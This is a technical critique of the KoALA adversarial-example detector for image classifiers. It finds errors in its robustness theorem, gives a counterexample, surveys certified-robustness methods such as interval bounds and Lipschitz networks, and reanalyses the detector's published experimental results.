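The sign error is simple to repair. If one feature j has to change by more than the best KL attack would change it, the largest possible value of v·δ is

$$|v_j|\,m_j+\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-m_j^2}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\ne j}v_i^2}.$$

If the best KL attack already changes j by enough, the second requirement doesn't lower the maximum, which stays at ε‖v‖. The attacker can choose any feature that would change the count, so a guarantee has to cover the feature for which this requirement lowers the maximum least.

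### From the budget to the gap between prototypes

The last step turns the condition in F.3 into a condition on the prototypes. Li and Shoukry consider the case in which a single feature j separates the two counts. They compute a number M such that, if the required change mⱼ exceeds M, the remaining budget is too small to fool the KL head. They then ask which values of τ make mⱼ that large. Their answer is

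$$\frac{|c^*_j-p^*_j|}{\mu(c^*,p^*)}\;<\;\tau\;<\;\frac{|\hat c_j-p^*_j|-M}{\mu(\hat c,p^*)+\|\delta\|_1/d},$$

where μ is the mean difference. The gap threshold Γ comes from requiring that this range contain at least one value. With

$$B=\left(\frac{\mu(\hat c,p^*)+\|\delta\|_1/d}{\mu(c^*,p^*)}-1\right)|c^*_j-p^*_j|,$$

it is the larger of

$$\frac{B\,p^*_j\|v\|}{p^*_j\|v\|-\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{p^*_j\|v\|\sqrt{\varepsilon^2\|v\|^2-K^2}+B\,p^*_j\|v\|^2}{p^*_j\|v\|^2\mp K}.$$

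The minus sign applies when the rival's prototype has the larger value in feature j.

The range for τ is too wide. The attacker can change the count in two ways, by making feature j stop counting against the rival or by making it start counting against the true class. Both must be expensive, because the attacker will choose the cheaper one. At this point in the proof, however, the range follows from taking the larger of two bounds where both have to hold. Making the other route expensive as well requires

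$$\tau\;>\;\frac{|c^*_j-p^*_j|+M}{\mu(c^*,p^*)-\|\delta\|_1/d},$$

which is a stricter lower limit than the one in the proof.

The derivation of Γ also proves the converse of what the theorem needs. The theorem needs a gap between the prototypes above Γ to guarantee that a suitable τ exists, but the derivation only shows that if a suitable τ exists, the gap exceeds Γ. For τ to exist, the embedding must be further from the rival's prototype than from the true one in feature j, by a certain amount. By the triangle inequality, the gap is at least as large as that excess. But a large gap doesn't guarantee the excess. If the true prototype has 0.1 in some feature, the rival has 0.5 and the embedding has 0.3, the gap is 0.4 but the embedding is equally far from both, so no suitable τ exists. In the appendix, the result is called "a necessary condition" and then used as a sufficient one.

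The argument covers only one separating feature, and adding more may not make the attacker's task harder. The proof also assumes that the best KL attack doesn't already meet any feature's requirement. With hundreds of features, some are likely to lie so close to the threshold that a tiny change, or none at all, is enough to meet their requirements. The count requirement then doesn't make the attack any harder, and only the KL head's own guarantee remains.

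Finally, Γ contains ‖v‖, which depends on the gap, and ‖δ‖₁, which depends on the attack, so it is not a fixed value to compare the gap with.

### An example in which the theorem fails

These errors leave the theorem unproved, and the earlier four-feature example shows that it is false. The prototypes in that example are A = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and B = (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5). Suppose a clean picture of class A has the embedding (0.22, 0.29, 0.29, 0.20), and the attacker swaps the first and last features.

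| Embedding | KL to A | KL to B | Count to A | Count to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.22, 0.29, 0.29, 0.20), clean | 0.193 | 0.231 | 1 | 2 | Accepts A |
| (0.20, 0.29, 0.29, 0.22), attacked | 0.231 | 0.193 | 2 | 1 | Accepts B |

Two features change by 0.02 each, and the detector accepts the wrong label. Every condition of the theorem holds:

- The features are positive and sum to one, as A1 requires.
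- The change has a Euclidean length of 0.0283, which serves as the budget ε in A2.
- The two features change by 9% and 10%, below the limit of 18.75% in A3.
- Both heads label the clean embedding A, as A4 requires.
- The prototypes differ by 0.4 in both the first and the last feature. The formula for Γ gives 0.063 for the first feature and 0.040 for the last, so the gap is more than six times as large as the theorem demands.

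The example even fits the special case in the proof, since only the last feature counts against the rival and not against the true class. For that feature, M is 0.035 and the proof's range for τ is 0.71 to 1.66, which includes the detector's setting of 0.75. The stricter lower limit is 1.04, but Li and Shoukry define τ as a number between 0 and 1, so no permitted value meets it.

The attack avoids the supposed trade-off because the two changes that best fool the KL head also push features across the thresholds for A and B. On the clean embedding, the last feature differs from A by 0.10, just below the threshold of 0.105, and the first feature differs from B by 0.12, just above the threshold of 0.1125. After the swap, the last feature counts against A and the first no longer counts against B.

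Choosing another τ does not help. Swapping the first and last features turns prototype A into prototype B and the clean embedding into the attacked one. So if the count head labels the clean embedding A for some τ, it labels the attacked one B for the same τ. This argument relies only on the two measures treating all features alike, so it also applies to Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

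The attack can be arbitrarily small. For every small positive s, both heads label the clean embedding (0.2091 + s, 0.2909, 0.2909, 0.2091 − s) as A, and swapping the outer features makes both label it B. The decimals are rounded from 23/110 and 16/55. The gap between the prototypes stays at 0.4 while the budget and Γ shrink towards zero. These embeddings lie close to a point where both heads switch labels together, and a large gap in one feature is not enough to keep such a point outside the budget. A valid theorem needs a condition on how far the clean embedding lies from the two heads' decision boundaries.

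### A threshold chosen after the attack

Even with a corrected range for τ, the proof would not apply to the detector that Li and Shoukry built. In their proof sketch, they argue that one can find a suitable threshold "for any given adversarial perturbation". But the detector has to fix its threshold first, and the attacker then chooses a perturbation with that threshold in mind. A guarantee therefore requires a single τ that works against every allowed perturbation, which is a much stronger claim than that each perturbation has a suitable τ.

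The range also depends on the clean embedding and the rival class. With ten classes, one τ would have to lie in the ranges for all nine rivals of every clean input. The dependence on the perturbation is easier to remove, because ‖δ‖₁ never exceeds ε√d, which can serve as the worst case. For 512 features, using this bound adds 0.044ε to the mean difference in the upper limit.

Checking the theorem's condition requires computing the range for a clean picture and seeing whether 0.75 lies in it. The formula uses p* and the true class's prototype, which are available for a test set but not for an input received in use. So even if the proof were correct, users could not have relied on it to decide which accepted labels to trust.

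### What a valid guarantee would need

A sound guarantee does follow from the same assumptions, though it uses only the KL head. Under A3, the logarithm of a feature can rise by at most 0.172 and fall by at most 0.208. The features in which the rival's prototype is larger account for half of ‖ĉ − c*‖₁, and those in which it is smaller account for the other half. Adding up the worst cases shows that the KL head cannot switch to the rival if

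$$K\;>\;0.19\,\|\hat c-c^*\|_1.$$

For the prototypes A and B, the right-hand side is 0.152. The original clean embedding (0.47, 0.21, 0.21, 0.11) has a KL margin of 0.58 and passes easily. The embedding (0.22, 0.29, 0.29, 0.20) has a margin of 0.038 and fails, as required.

This test also works on received inputs. Suppose the detector accepts the label y, and at the received embedding the KL margin of y over every rival label exceeds 0.19 times the l1 distance between their prototypes. If the attack satisfied A3, the KL head must also have labelled the original embedding y, because the same two limits on the logarithms apply in reverse. By A4, y is then the true label, which the check establishes without using the second head.

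A similar argument certifies the count head. If every feature changes by at most ε, each difference from a prototype moves by at most ε and the threshold by at most τε. With τ = 0.75, a feature whose difference is more than 1.75ε from the threshold cannot change whether it counts. If the remaining features are too few to reverse the order of the counts, the label cannot change. For the embedding (0.47, 0.21, 0.21, 0.11), three features are only 0.00125 from the threshold, so this test certifies budgets up to about 0.0007. The certified budget cannot be much larger, because a change of 0.01 already makes the count head switch labels.

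The KL head is far more stable at that embedding. For changes that keep the sum at one, its label does not change at any l-infinity budget below 0.18, where an attacker can first make the first and last features equal. The pair accepts a wrong label at 0.27. The smallest budget that allows an attacker to fool both heads together is therefore between 0.18 and 0.27, and the count head can only provide a benefit within that interval.

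To find it, one would fix τ and search for a change that satisfies both fooling conditions. The count conditions become linear once one specifies which features exceed each threshold and whether each feature lies above or below each prototype. The exact KL condition is a sum with one term per feature, so straight lines can bound each logarithm from above and below. A branch-and-bound solver could handle the count conditions and these bounds together. It would have few cases to check with four features, but 512 features would give far too many to list, so it would have to discard most of them early.

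To certify a received input, the same search would start from its embedding and look for any other label on which the heads could agree within the budget. Every quantity this search needs is known. The result would hold for the detector's actual threshold and for all attacks at once, neither of which Theorem 3.1 covers. It would still depend on a limit on how far the features can move, either A3 or a single ε, and an attacker who changes pixels is bound by that limit only if the encoder enforces it.

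## From a pixel budget to a bound on feature changes

An attacker changes pixels, but the guarantees for KoALA's heads assume a limit on how far the features move. Li and Shoukry connect the two only by describing the feature budget in A2 as "following from the Lipschitz continuity of the backbone encoder". Lipschitz continuity means only that some finite Lipschitz constant L exists, whereas a guarantee requires an upper limit on its value. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has such a constant, unless it contains attention layers.

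The two budgets also use different norms, l-infinity for the pixels and l2 for the features.

### The composition theorem

Write φ for the encoder, f for the head, d for a distance between inputs and D for a distance between embeddings. Khan and colleagues make two assumptions about an input x:

- The encoder stretches distances from x by at most a factor of L, so D(φ(x), φ(y)) ≤ L·d(x, y) for every input y.
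- The head gives the same label to every embedding within ε of φ(x).

By their theorem, the encoder and head together then give the same label to every input within ε/L of x. This holds because the embedding of any such input lies at most L × ε/L = ε from φ(x), and the head's label does not change within that distance.

For example, if an encoder has L = 10 and its head is robust to feature changes of up to 0.5, the two together are robust to input changes of up to 0.05.

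Khan and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but its proof works for any property that holds throughout the ball of embeddings, not just the one they apply it to. If two heads never share a wrong label within ε of φ(x), no input within ε/L of x can make them do so. The theorem therefore turns a joint certificate for features into one for pixels. It also holds when the two distances differ, for example when d is the l-infinity distance between pictures and D is the l2 distance between embeddings.

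### Training an encoder to stretch less

Khan and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, they add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the encoder if the embeddings of the clean and noisy images are further apart than L times the distance between the images. During this stage, they also train the encoder to classify, using a linear output layer. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and fit a nearest-prototype head with one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that passes through the encoder like any other input.

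With a target of L = 0.032, this model kept 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under a PGD attack at an l-infinity budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of every model without the Lipschitz penalty fell to nearly zero. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack needed an average change of 0.194 to fool the prototype model, with or without the penalty.

Khan and colleagues call these results empirical because the encoder doesn't reliably meet its target. The stretch exceeded 0.032 on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, where it averaged 0.081. Making the penalty ten times heavier on CIFAR-10 reduced the violations to 40% of pairs but lowered clean accuracy from 75.5% to 67.0%.

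Meeting the target on every sampled pair would not certify an encoder, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. For example, an encoder that copies one direction of a CIFAR-10 picture into a feature and ignores the other 3,071 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an attacker can reach that stretch by perturbing the picture along the copied direction. On random noise, the encoder's typical stretch is only 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, and about 92% of sampled pairs would meet the target of 0.032.

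The 52.9% is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since it comes from one attack with a single random start. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a network still labelled correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starts. An exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network label it a 2.

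The norms also differ, since Khan and colleagues use l2 distances in the theorem but an l-infinity budget for PGD. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.20 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 5.6. If L really were 0.032, the embedding could still move by as much as 0.18, so a certificate at this budget would need a hypothesis margin above 0.18.

### The conversion for KoALA

A pixel budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an l2 change of up to 0.435 in the image. If the encoder has an l2 Lipschitz constant of L, its features can change by up to 0.435L.

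KoALA's assumption A3 caps each feature's relative change at 3/16. With 512 nearly equal features, each may therefore change by about 0.00037. Changing all of them by this amount gives an l2 length of √512 × 0.00037 ≈ 0.0083. To keep feature changes within that length, the encoder would need a Lipschitz constant of about 0.0083/0.435 ≈ 0.019.

Even an l2 constant of 0.019 would not guarantee A3, because the encoder could put the whole change into one feature, which would then move about 23 times as far as A3 allows. Ruling this out with an l2 constant alone would require a constant of about 0.0008.

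Li and Shoukry do not compute such a constant. As a rough comparison, *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) tightened the proven bound for a CIFAR-10 network from 35.45 to 13.58. That network's outputs are on a different scale from KoALA's normalised features, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

Normalisation itself accounts for much of the reduction in feature changes. Li and Shoukry mention softmax as one way to satisfy A1. Softmax replaces each raw feature z with eᶻ and divides the results by their sum. If no raw feature moves by more than η, each normalised feature changes by a factor between e^(−2η) and e^(2η). A3 therefore holds whenever η is at most 0.086, however large or small the individual features are. At a pixel budget of 2/255, raw features could move 11 times as far as the pixels without violating A3.

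This target is much easier to meet than one would expect from the figure of 0.019, but it still requires a proven bound on each raw feature. Such a bound can come from the l-infinity budget without an intermediate l2 bound.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for every pixel and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b, Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and radius r:

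$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

Here |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never decreases when its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

Take a picture with two pixels, (0.5, 0.4), and a budget of 0.1. The network computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad M=h_1-h_2-0.5,$$

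where M is the margin of the true class. The clean margin is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3.

1. Before the ReLUs, the centres are 0.9 and 0.1, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The ranges are [0.7, 1.1] and [−0.1, 0.3].
2. After the ReLUs, they are [0.7, 1.1] and [0, 0.3].
3. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the test is inconclusive.

The true minimum is 0.1, so no attack within the budget succeeds. IBP misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. For h₁ to reach 0.7, both pixels must fall, but for h₂ to reach 0.3, the first pixel must rise.

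Errors of this kind compound with depth. Each output of a 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels is a weighted sum of 576 inputs. If the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is common at the start of training, one layer multiplies the radius by about 27. Even if each ReLU halves the radius, three layers expand a radius of 2/255 to about 19, while the activations are typically around 1.

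IBP takes only about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network with a penalty on the worst case its interval bounds allow can make those bounds tight. They also tighten the bound at the last layer by subtracting the two classes' weight vectors before computing it. If both scores depend on the same neuron, most of its effect may then cancel.

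The ranges also bound distances to a prototype. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, takes the end of each feature's range that is farther from a fixed vector and adds up the squared differences. In that paper the fixed vector holds a second network's features, but it could equally be a class prototype. With the ranges above, the squared distance to a prototype at (1, 0) is at most 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Using the nearer ends instead gives a squared distance of at least 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 to a rival at (0, 1). A Euclidean prototype head would therefore keep its label throughout these ranges.

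### Linear bounds and branch and bound

A linear relaxation starts from the same pixel ranges but tracks how each neuron depends on the pixels, bounding it above and below by linear functions of them. A ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative is linear over that range, so relaxing it adds no error. If the range includes zero, the relaxation bounds the ReLU with straight lines above and below it.

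In the two-pixel example, only the second ReLU needs this treatment. For inputs t between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(t) is at most 0.75(t + 0.1). Substituting this into the margin gives

$$M \ge 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.575.$$

The right-hand side reaches its lowest value within the budget, 0.05, at (0.4, 0.3). This is below the true minimum of 0.1 but still positive, so the label is certified.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at the bend. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, it is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1. But each further ReLU whose range includes zero can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

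A network can resist attacks and still be too hard for these tools to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that had 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. They ran α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, on the first ten pictures for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them. De Palma certified 1.2% of the first 500 pictures on a similar network, with up to 600 seconds for each. KoALA's fine-tuning uses only clean pictures and does nothing to limit the encoder's sensitivity, so its encoder would probably be at least as hard to certify.

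### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A Lipschitz certificate needs only the network's Lipschitz constant L and its scores on the clean input. The certified l2 radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single pass through the network.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on L. This limit is usually far too large for an ordinary network, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call numerical bounds on standard pretrained networks "vacuous". Their detector can instead estimate a constant near each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it rejected every successful attack tested within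 its l2 budget, but only 62% to 82% of those attacks were also formally certified.

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid the problem by limiting every layer's Lipschitz constant to 1, commonly with orthogonal weight matrices. These matrices preserve l2 length, so the product of the layers' constants is a much better estimate of the whole network's constant.

The remaining loss comes from converting between norms. In the two-pixel example, the product of the layer constants is 2, which equals the margin's l2 Lipschitz constant. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an l2 length of up to 0.141, so the bound on the margin's fall is 0.283, which leaves a margin of 0.017. The largest possible fall is 0.2. The conversion therefore overstates the fall by a factor of √2 here, and by up to √3072 ≈ 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

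*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Its network, BRONet, certified 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 budget of 108/255. Covering an l-infinity budget of 2/255 requires an l2 budget of about 111/255, so the conversion certifies at most 42.5% of images at that l-infinity budget. The same network kept 68.8% accuracy under l-infinity attacks at 2/255.

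An l2 budget converts to a smaller l-infinity budget on larger pictures. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled l2-certified networks to more than a billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 budget of 1. For 224 × 224 pictures, that covers an l-infinity budget of only 0.66/255, less than one colour step.

KoALA's CLIP version may face a further obstacle because many CLIP image encoders are transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the weights it applies to the input depend on that input. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a finite constant may still exist over images, but it could be very large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

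### Networks built from l-infinity distances

Another design avoids norm conversion altogether. Each neuron in an l-infinity-distance network computes

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b,$$

the largest difference between its inputs and a stored vector w, plus a constant. If no input moves by more than ε, neither does this distance. The same holds for every later layer, so a pixel budget of ε limits every feature and every score to a change of ε. The label is certified if the top score leads by more than 2ε.

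*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two layers of these neurons can certify every picture in a training set if pictures of different classes are far enough apart. CIFAR-10 meets this condition for budgets well above 8/255. But the network in the proof finds the nearest training picture, so the result is little evidence of accuracy on new pictures. The paper contrasts its theorem with an earlier one, which gives a set of only three points on which interval bounds cannot certify any conventional network as perfectly robust.

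The certificate becomes loose when the features move less than ε, or when the two leading scores move together instead of in opposite directions. Training is the larger difficulty, because a maximum depends on one input at a time and most of the gradient is therefore zero. Researchers train with a smoother distance and gradually sharpen it, but the smooth version of a six-layer network can have a Lipschitz constant of about 568. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues changed the training loss to allow for this, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%, a record at the time.

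### Current certified accuracies

The strongest recent results for ReLU networks come from training that combines attacks with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT first trains a teacher network on attacked images. A second network then learns to match the teacher's predictions on clean images even when its own input is attacked, while an IBP term keeps its bounds tight. De Palma's CC-Dist matches the teacher's features instead of its predictions. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with a separate network for each budget.

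| Method | Clean (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Clean (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| CC-Dist, 2026, mean of six runs | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| IBP training alone | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At 2/255, the newer methods certify about nine percentage points more than IBP alone. At 8/255, they hardly improve on it, and SortNet, an older design, still certifies the most. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) had already increased SortNet's figure to 41.8% by adding generated training images. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at the larger budget.

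Better verification could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 8/255, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 68.4% and 36.7% at those radii. Training accounts for most of the lost accuracy. At 8/255, the certified network's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's.

AD-CERT and CC-Dist use a seven-layer convolutional network. KoALA's ResNet-18 is deeper, but training that architecture for certification is at least feasible. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies a related method, CROWN-IBP, to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

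### From feature bounds to a joint certificate

The KL head turns out to be easy to verify if the normalisation is a softmax. Softmax makes log pᵢ equal to the raw feature zᵢ minus a term that is the same for every feature. The entries of each prototype sum to one, so this term cancels when one class's divergence is subtracted from another's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat c\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(c^*\|\,p)=\text{constant}+\sum_i (c^*_i-\hat c_i)\,z_i.$$

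Therefore, the KL head is an ordinary linear output layer on the raw features, with the prototypes as its weights, so existing verifiers can handle it without modification. If no raw feature moves by more than η, the margin falls by at most η‖c* − ĉ‖₁. For the four-feature prototypes A and B, this l1 distance is 0.8. The clean embedding (0.47, 0.21, 0.21, 0.11) has a KL margin of 0.58, so its label cannot change as long as no raw feature moves by more than 0.72.

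Adding a second head raises the question of how much the feature bounds should retain. In the earlier example of two weighted prototype heads, raising one pixel by δ raises the first feature by δ and lowers the second by 3δ. For an embedding exactly on the true prototype, the margins become

$$M_1=0.2-0.4\,\delta,\qquad M_2=0.68+2\,\delta.$$

The first head fails only if δ is at least 0.5, and the second only if δ is −0.34 or lower, so no change to the pixel fools both.

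Interval bounds cannot prove that the pair is safe at every budget. They limit the first feature's change to ε and the second's to 3ε, but they allow both features to fall at once, which no pixel change can cause. If both could fall by the full amount, both heads would be fooled once ε reached 0.155. Linear bounds avoid this problem because they express both features in terms of the same pixel change δ. In a weighted average of the two margins, with weights 5/6 and 1/6, δ cancels and leaves 0.28. At least one margin is therefore always positive, so the pair is safe at any budget.

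Bounds that let every feature vary independently therefore allow the worst case shared by heads with the same prototypes. A useful joint certificate must preserve the features' dependence on the pixels when bounding the heads' outputs. If both heads are linear in the raw features, existing software can do this. For each wrong label and each choice of λ, the verifier is given a single output whose weights are the mixture of the two margins' weights.

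A real encoder is not linear, so its linear bounds are somewhat loose. The gain would also be smaller than in a one-pixel example, since an attacker with thousands of pixels has many more ways to lower both margins.

KoALA's count head is harder to include. If the bounds don't determine whether each of 20 features counts against a prototype, that prototype alone gives 2^20 cases, about a million, and the search also has to split the encoder's ReLUs.

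A certificate for one head already covers the pair, so it would make sense to test the KL head first. The computationally intensive search is then needed only for classes that the KL head might confuse with the true class. To keep the number of such classes small, one could replace KoALA's fine-tuning on clean images with certified training of the encoder and KL head together, using the same losses that train an ordinary linear output layer.

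## What the detector's experiments show

Li and Shoukry tested the ResNet-18 version of KoALA on CIFAR-10 and the CLIP version on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each test used 5,000 clean images and an attacked copy of every one, at l-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack.

### What counts as a detection

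Researchers usually describe a detector by its recall (the share of attacks it catches) and its precision (the share of its detections that are real attacks). KoALA returns either a label or a rejection, so Li and Shoukry had to decide how to score each outcome.

| What the detector does | On a clean image | On an attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the true label | Success | Success (true positive) |
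| Rejects | Failure (false positive) | Success (true positive) |
| Accepts a wrong label | Failure (false positive) | Failure (false negative) |

An attacked image counts as a true positive even when the detector raises no alarm, as long as the accepted label is right. A clean image counts as a false positive if the accepted label is wrong, even though the detector raised no alarm.

Recall in this sense is the share of attacked images that do not end in an accepted error. This is a reasonable measure, since the failures are the cases where both heads agree on a wrong label. But it isn't a detection rate, and a classifier with no detector can score well on it. The undefended ResNet-18 correctly labelled 95.2% of clean images and 45.5% of images attacked with PGD at 2/255. Under these rules, it would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.455 without raising an alarm.

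Recall and detection rate differ greatly for KoALA+, the variant with added class codes. On CIFAR-10 its recall is 0.97, but its detection rate under PGD is 71%. If both figures describe the same attacked images, KoALA+ accepted about 26% of them with the right label and about 3% with a wrong one. That would satisfy someone who only needs correct labels, but someone who wants to know when an attack is under way would miss more than a quarter of the attempts.

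### Results for the basic pair

The table gives the results for the KL and L0-count heads under PGD, out of 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images in each column.

| | ResNet, 2/255 | ResNet, 4/255 | CLIP, 2/255 | CLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images rejected or labelled correctly | 4,035 | 3,886 | 4,272 | 4,111 |
| Attacked images accepted with a wrong label | 965 | 1,114 | 728 | 889 |
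| Clean images rejected or mislabelled | 260 | 260 | 2,206 | 2,206 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

In the second row, PGD at 2/255 made both ResNet heads agree on a wrong label for 965 images. At most 260 of those were already failures before the attack, so the attack turned a correct, accepted label into an undetected error for at least 705 images. Because of the 965 errors, no joint certificate for this detector could cover more than 80.7% of the test images at 2/255, whatever the proof technique, and a stronger attack could only lower that limit.

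CLIP has the higher recall but is the worse system overall. It fails on 44% of clean images, so by Tramèr's measure, which also requires a correct label on the clean image, it handles at most 56% of inputs robustly. A detector that rejected everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 in this test. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) would be 0.67, not far below the 0.74 that CLIP gets at 2/255.

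Most of these clean failures probably come from the underlying classifier. Undefended CLIP mislabels about 2,106 of 5,000 clean images, while the detector fails on about 2,206. With ResNet, the undefended classifier mislabels about 242 and the detector fails on about 260. The published counts don't separate rejections from wrong labels, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

The ResNet figure is also in some doubt. A count of 260 failures matches the clean accuracy of 94.78% that Li and Shoukry give for this pair, but elsewhere they give 85.04% and 74.48%. At 74.48%, there would be 1,276 failures, and the precision would be 0.76 instead of 0.94.

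### When attacks are rare

The precision of 0.94 assumes that half of all inputs are attacks. Suppose instead that 100 inputs in 10,000 are. With the ResNet pair at 2/255:

- Of the 100 attacked images, about 81 count as true positives.
- Of the 9,900 clean images, 5.2% count as false positives, which is about 515.
- The precision is therefore 81/(81 + 515) ≈ 0.14.

For CLIP the same calculation gives 0.02. If the ResNet pair's clean accuracy were really 74.48%, its precision would be 0.03.

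None of these figures is the probability that a given alarm is genuine, because the scoring rule mixes alarms with accepted labels on both sides. Calculating that probability would require separate counts of rejected clean images and rejected attacked images. Still, the drop from 0.94 to 0.14 occurs without any change in the detector, so precision measured on a half-attacked test set is a very poor guide to ordinary use.

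### Images that meet the theorem's condition

Li and Shoukry also used these tests to check their theorem, which requires a large enough gap between two prototypes in some feature. They scored the images that met this condition separately from those that did not.

| | Images that comply | Attacks handled | Other images | Attacks handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 2/255 | 3,345 | 3,345 | 1,655 | 690 |
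| ResNet, 4/255 | 2,967 | 2,967 | 2,033 | 919 |
| CLIP, 2/255 | 510 | 510 | 4,490 | 3,762 |
| CLIP, 4/255 | 556 | 556 | 4,444 | 3,555 |

The detector has perfect accuracy, precision and recall on the complying images, which Li and Shoukry take as strong support for their guarantee. They acknowledge that the perfect precision follows from the theorem's assumption that both heads label the clean image correctly. An image that fails this test cannot comply, so all 260 clean failures for ResNet and all 2,206 for CLIP are in the other group. The complying group therefore has no false positives, and any detector would have a precision of 1.0 on it.

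Only the recall tests the theorem. Taken at face value, 3,345 successes without a failure suggest that fewer than about one in 1,000 such images would fail under the same attack. The theorem could still be false, because images like the earlier counterexample may be uncommon, or PGD may not find the right perturbation for them.

The sorting is a bigger problem. The threshold Γ depends on how far the attack moved the features, so the images can be sorted only after the attack. An attack that barely moves the embedding gives a lower threshold, which makes the image more likely to comply. The complying group may therefore contain a disproportionate number of images on which the attack failed, and those count as successes anyway.

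The number of CLIP images that meet the condition rises from 510 at a budget of 2/255 to 556 at 4/255. This couldn't happen if the condition were a worst-case guarantee, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so any image guaranteed at the larger budget would also be guaranteed at the smaller one. At least 46 images met the condition at 4/255 but not at 2/255, so the sorting must reflect the particular attack or some other detail of the run.

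The sorting also seems to have left out one of the assumptions. When Li and Shoukry revised the paper, they made A3, the limit on each feature's relative change, eight times stricter, but the counts of complying images stayed the same. If they had checked A3 for each image, at least a few would probably have failed to comply with the stricter limit.

On CLIP, the gap between prototypes that the theorem describes doesn't explain the detector's success. At 2/255, nearly 90% of the attacks the detector handled were on images that don't meet the theorem's condition. It handled 84% of the attacks on such images, compared with 42% for ResNet.

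A fairer test would decide which images comply before any attack, and then attack those images with a method built to fool both heads.

### Other combinations of heads

Li and Shoukry compared the KL and L0-count pair with combinations that include a cosine head. For each combination they fine-tuned the encoder with a matching loss. These are the results at 2/255:

| Heads | ResNet precision | ResNet recall | CLIP precision | CLIP recall |
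|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL and L0-count | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| L0-count and cosine | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| KL and cosine | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| KL, L0-count and cosine | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

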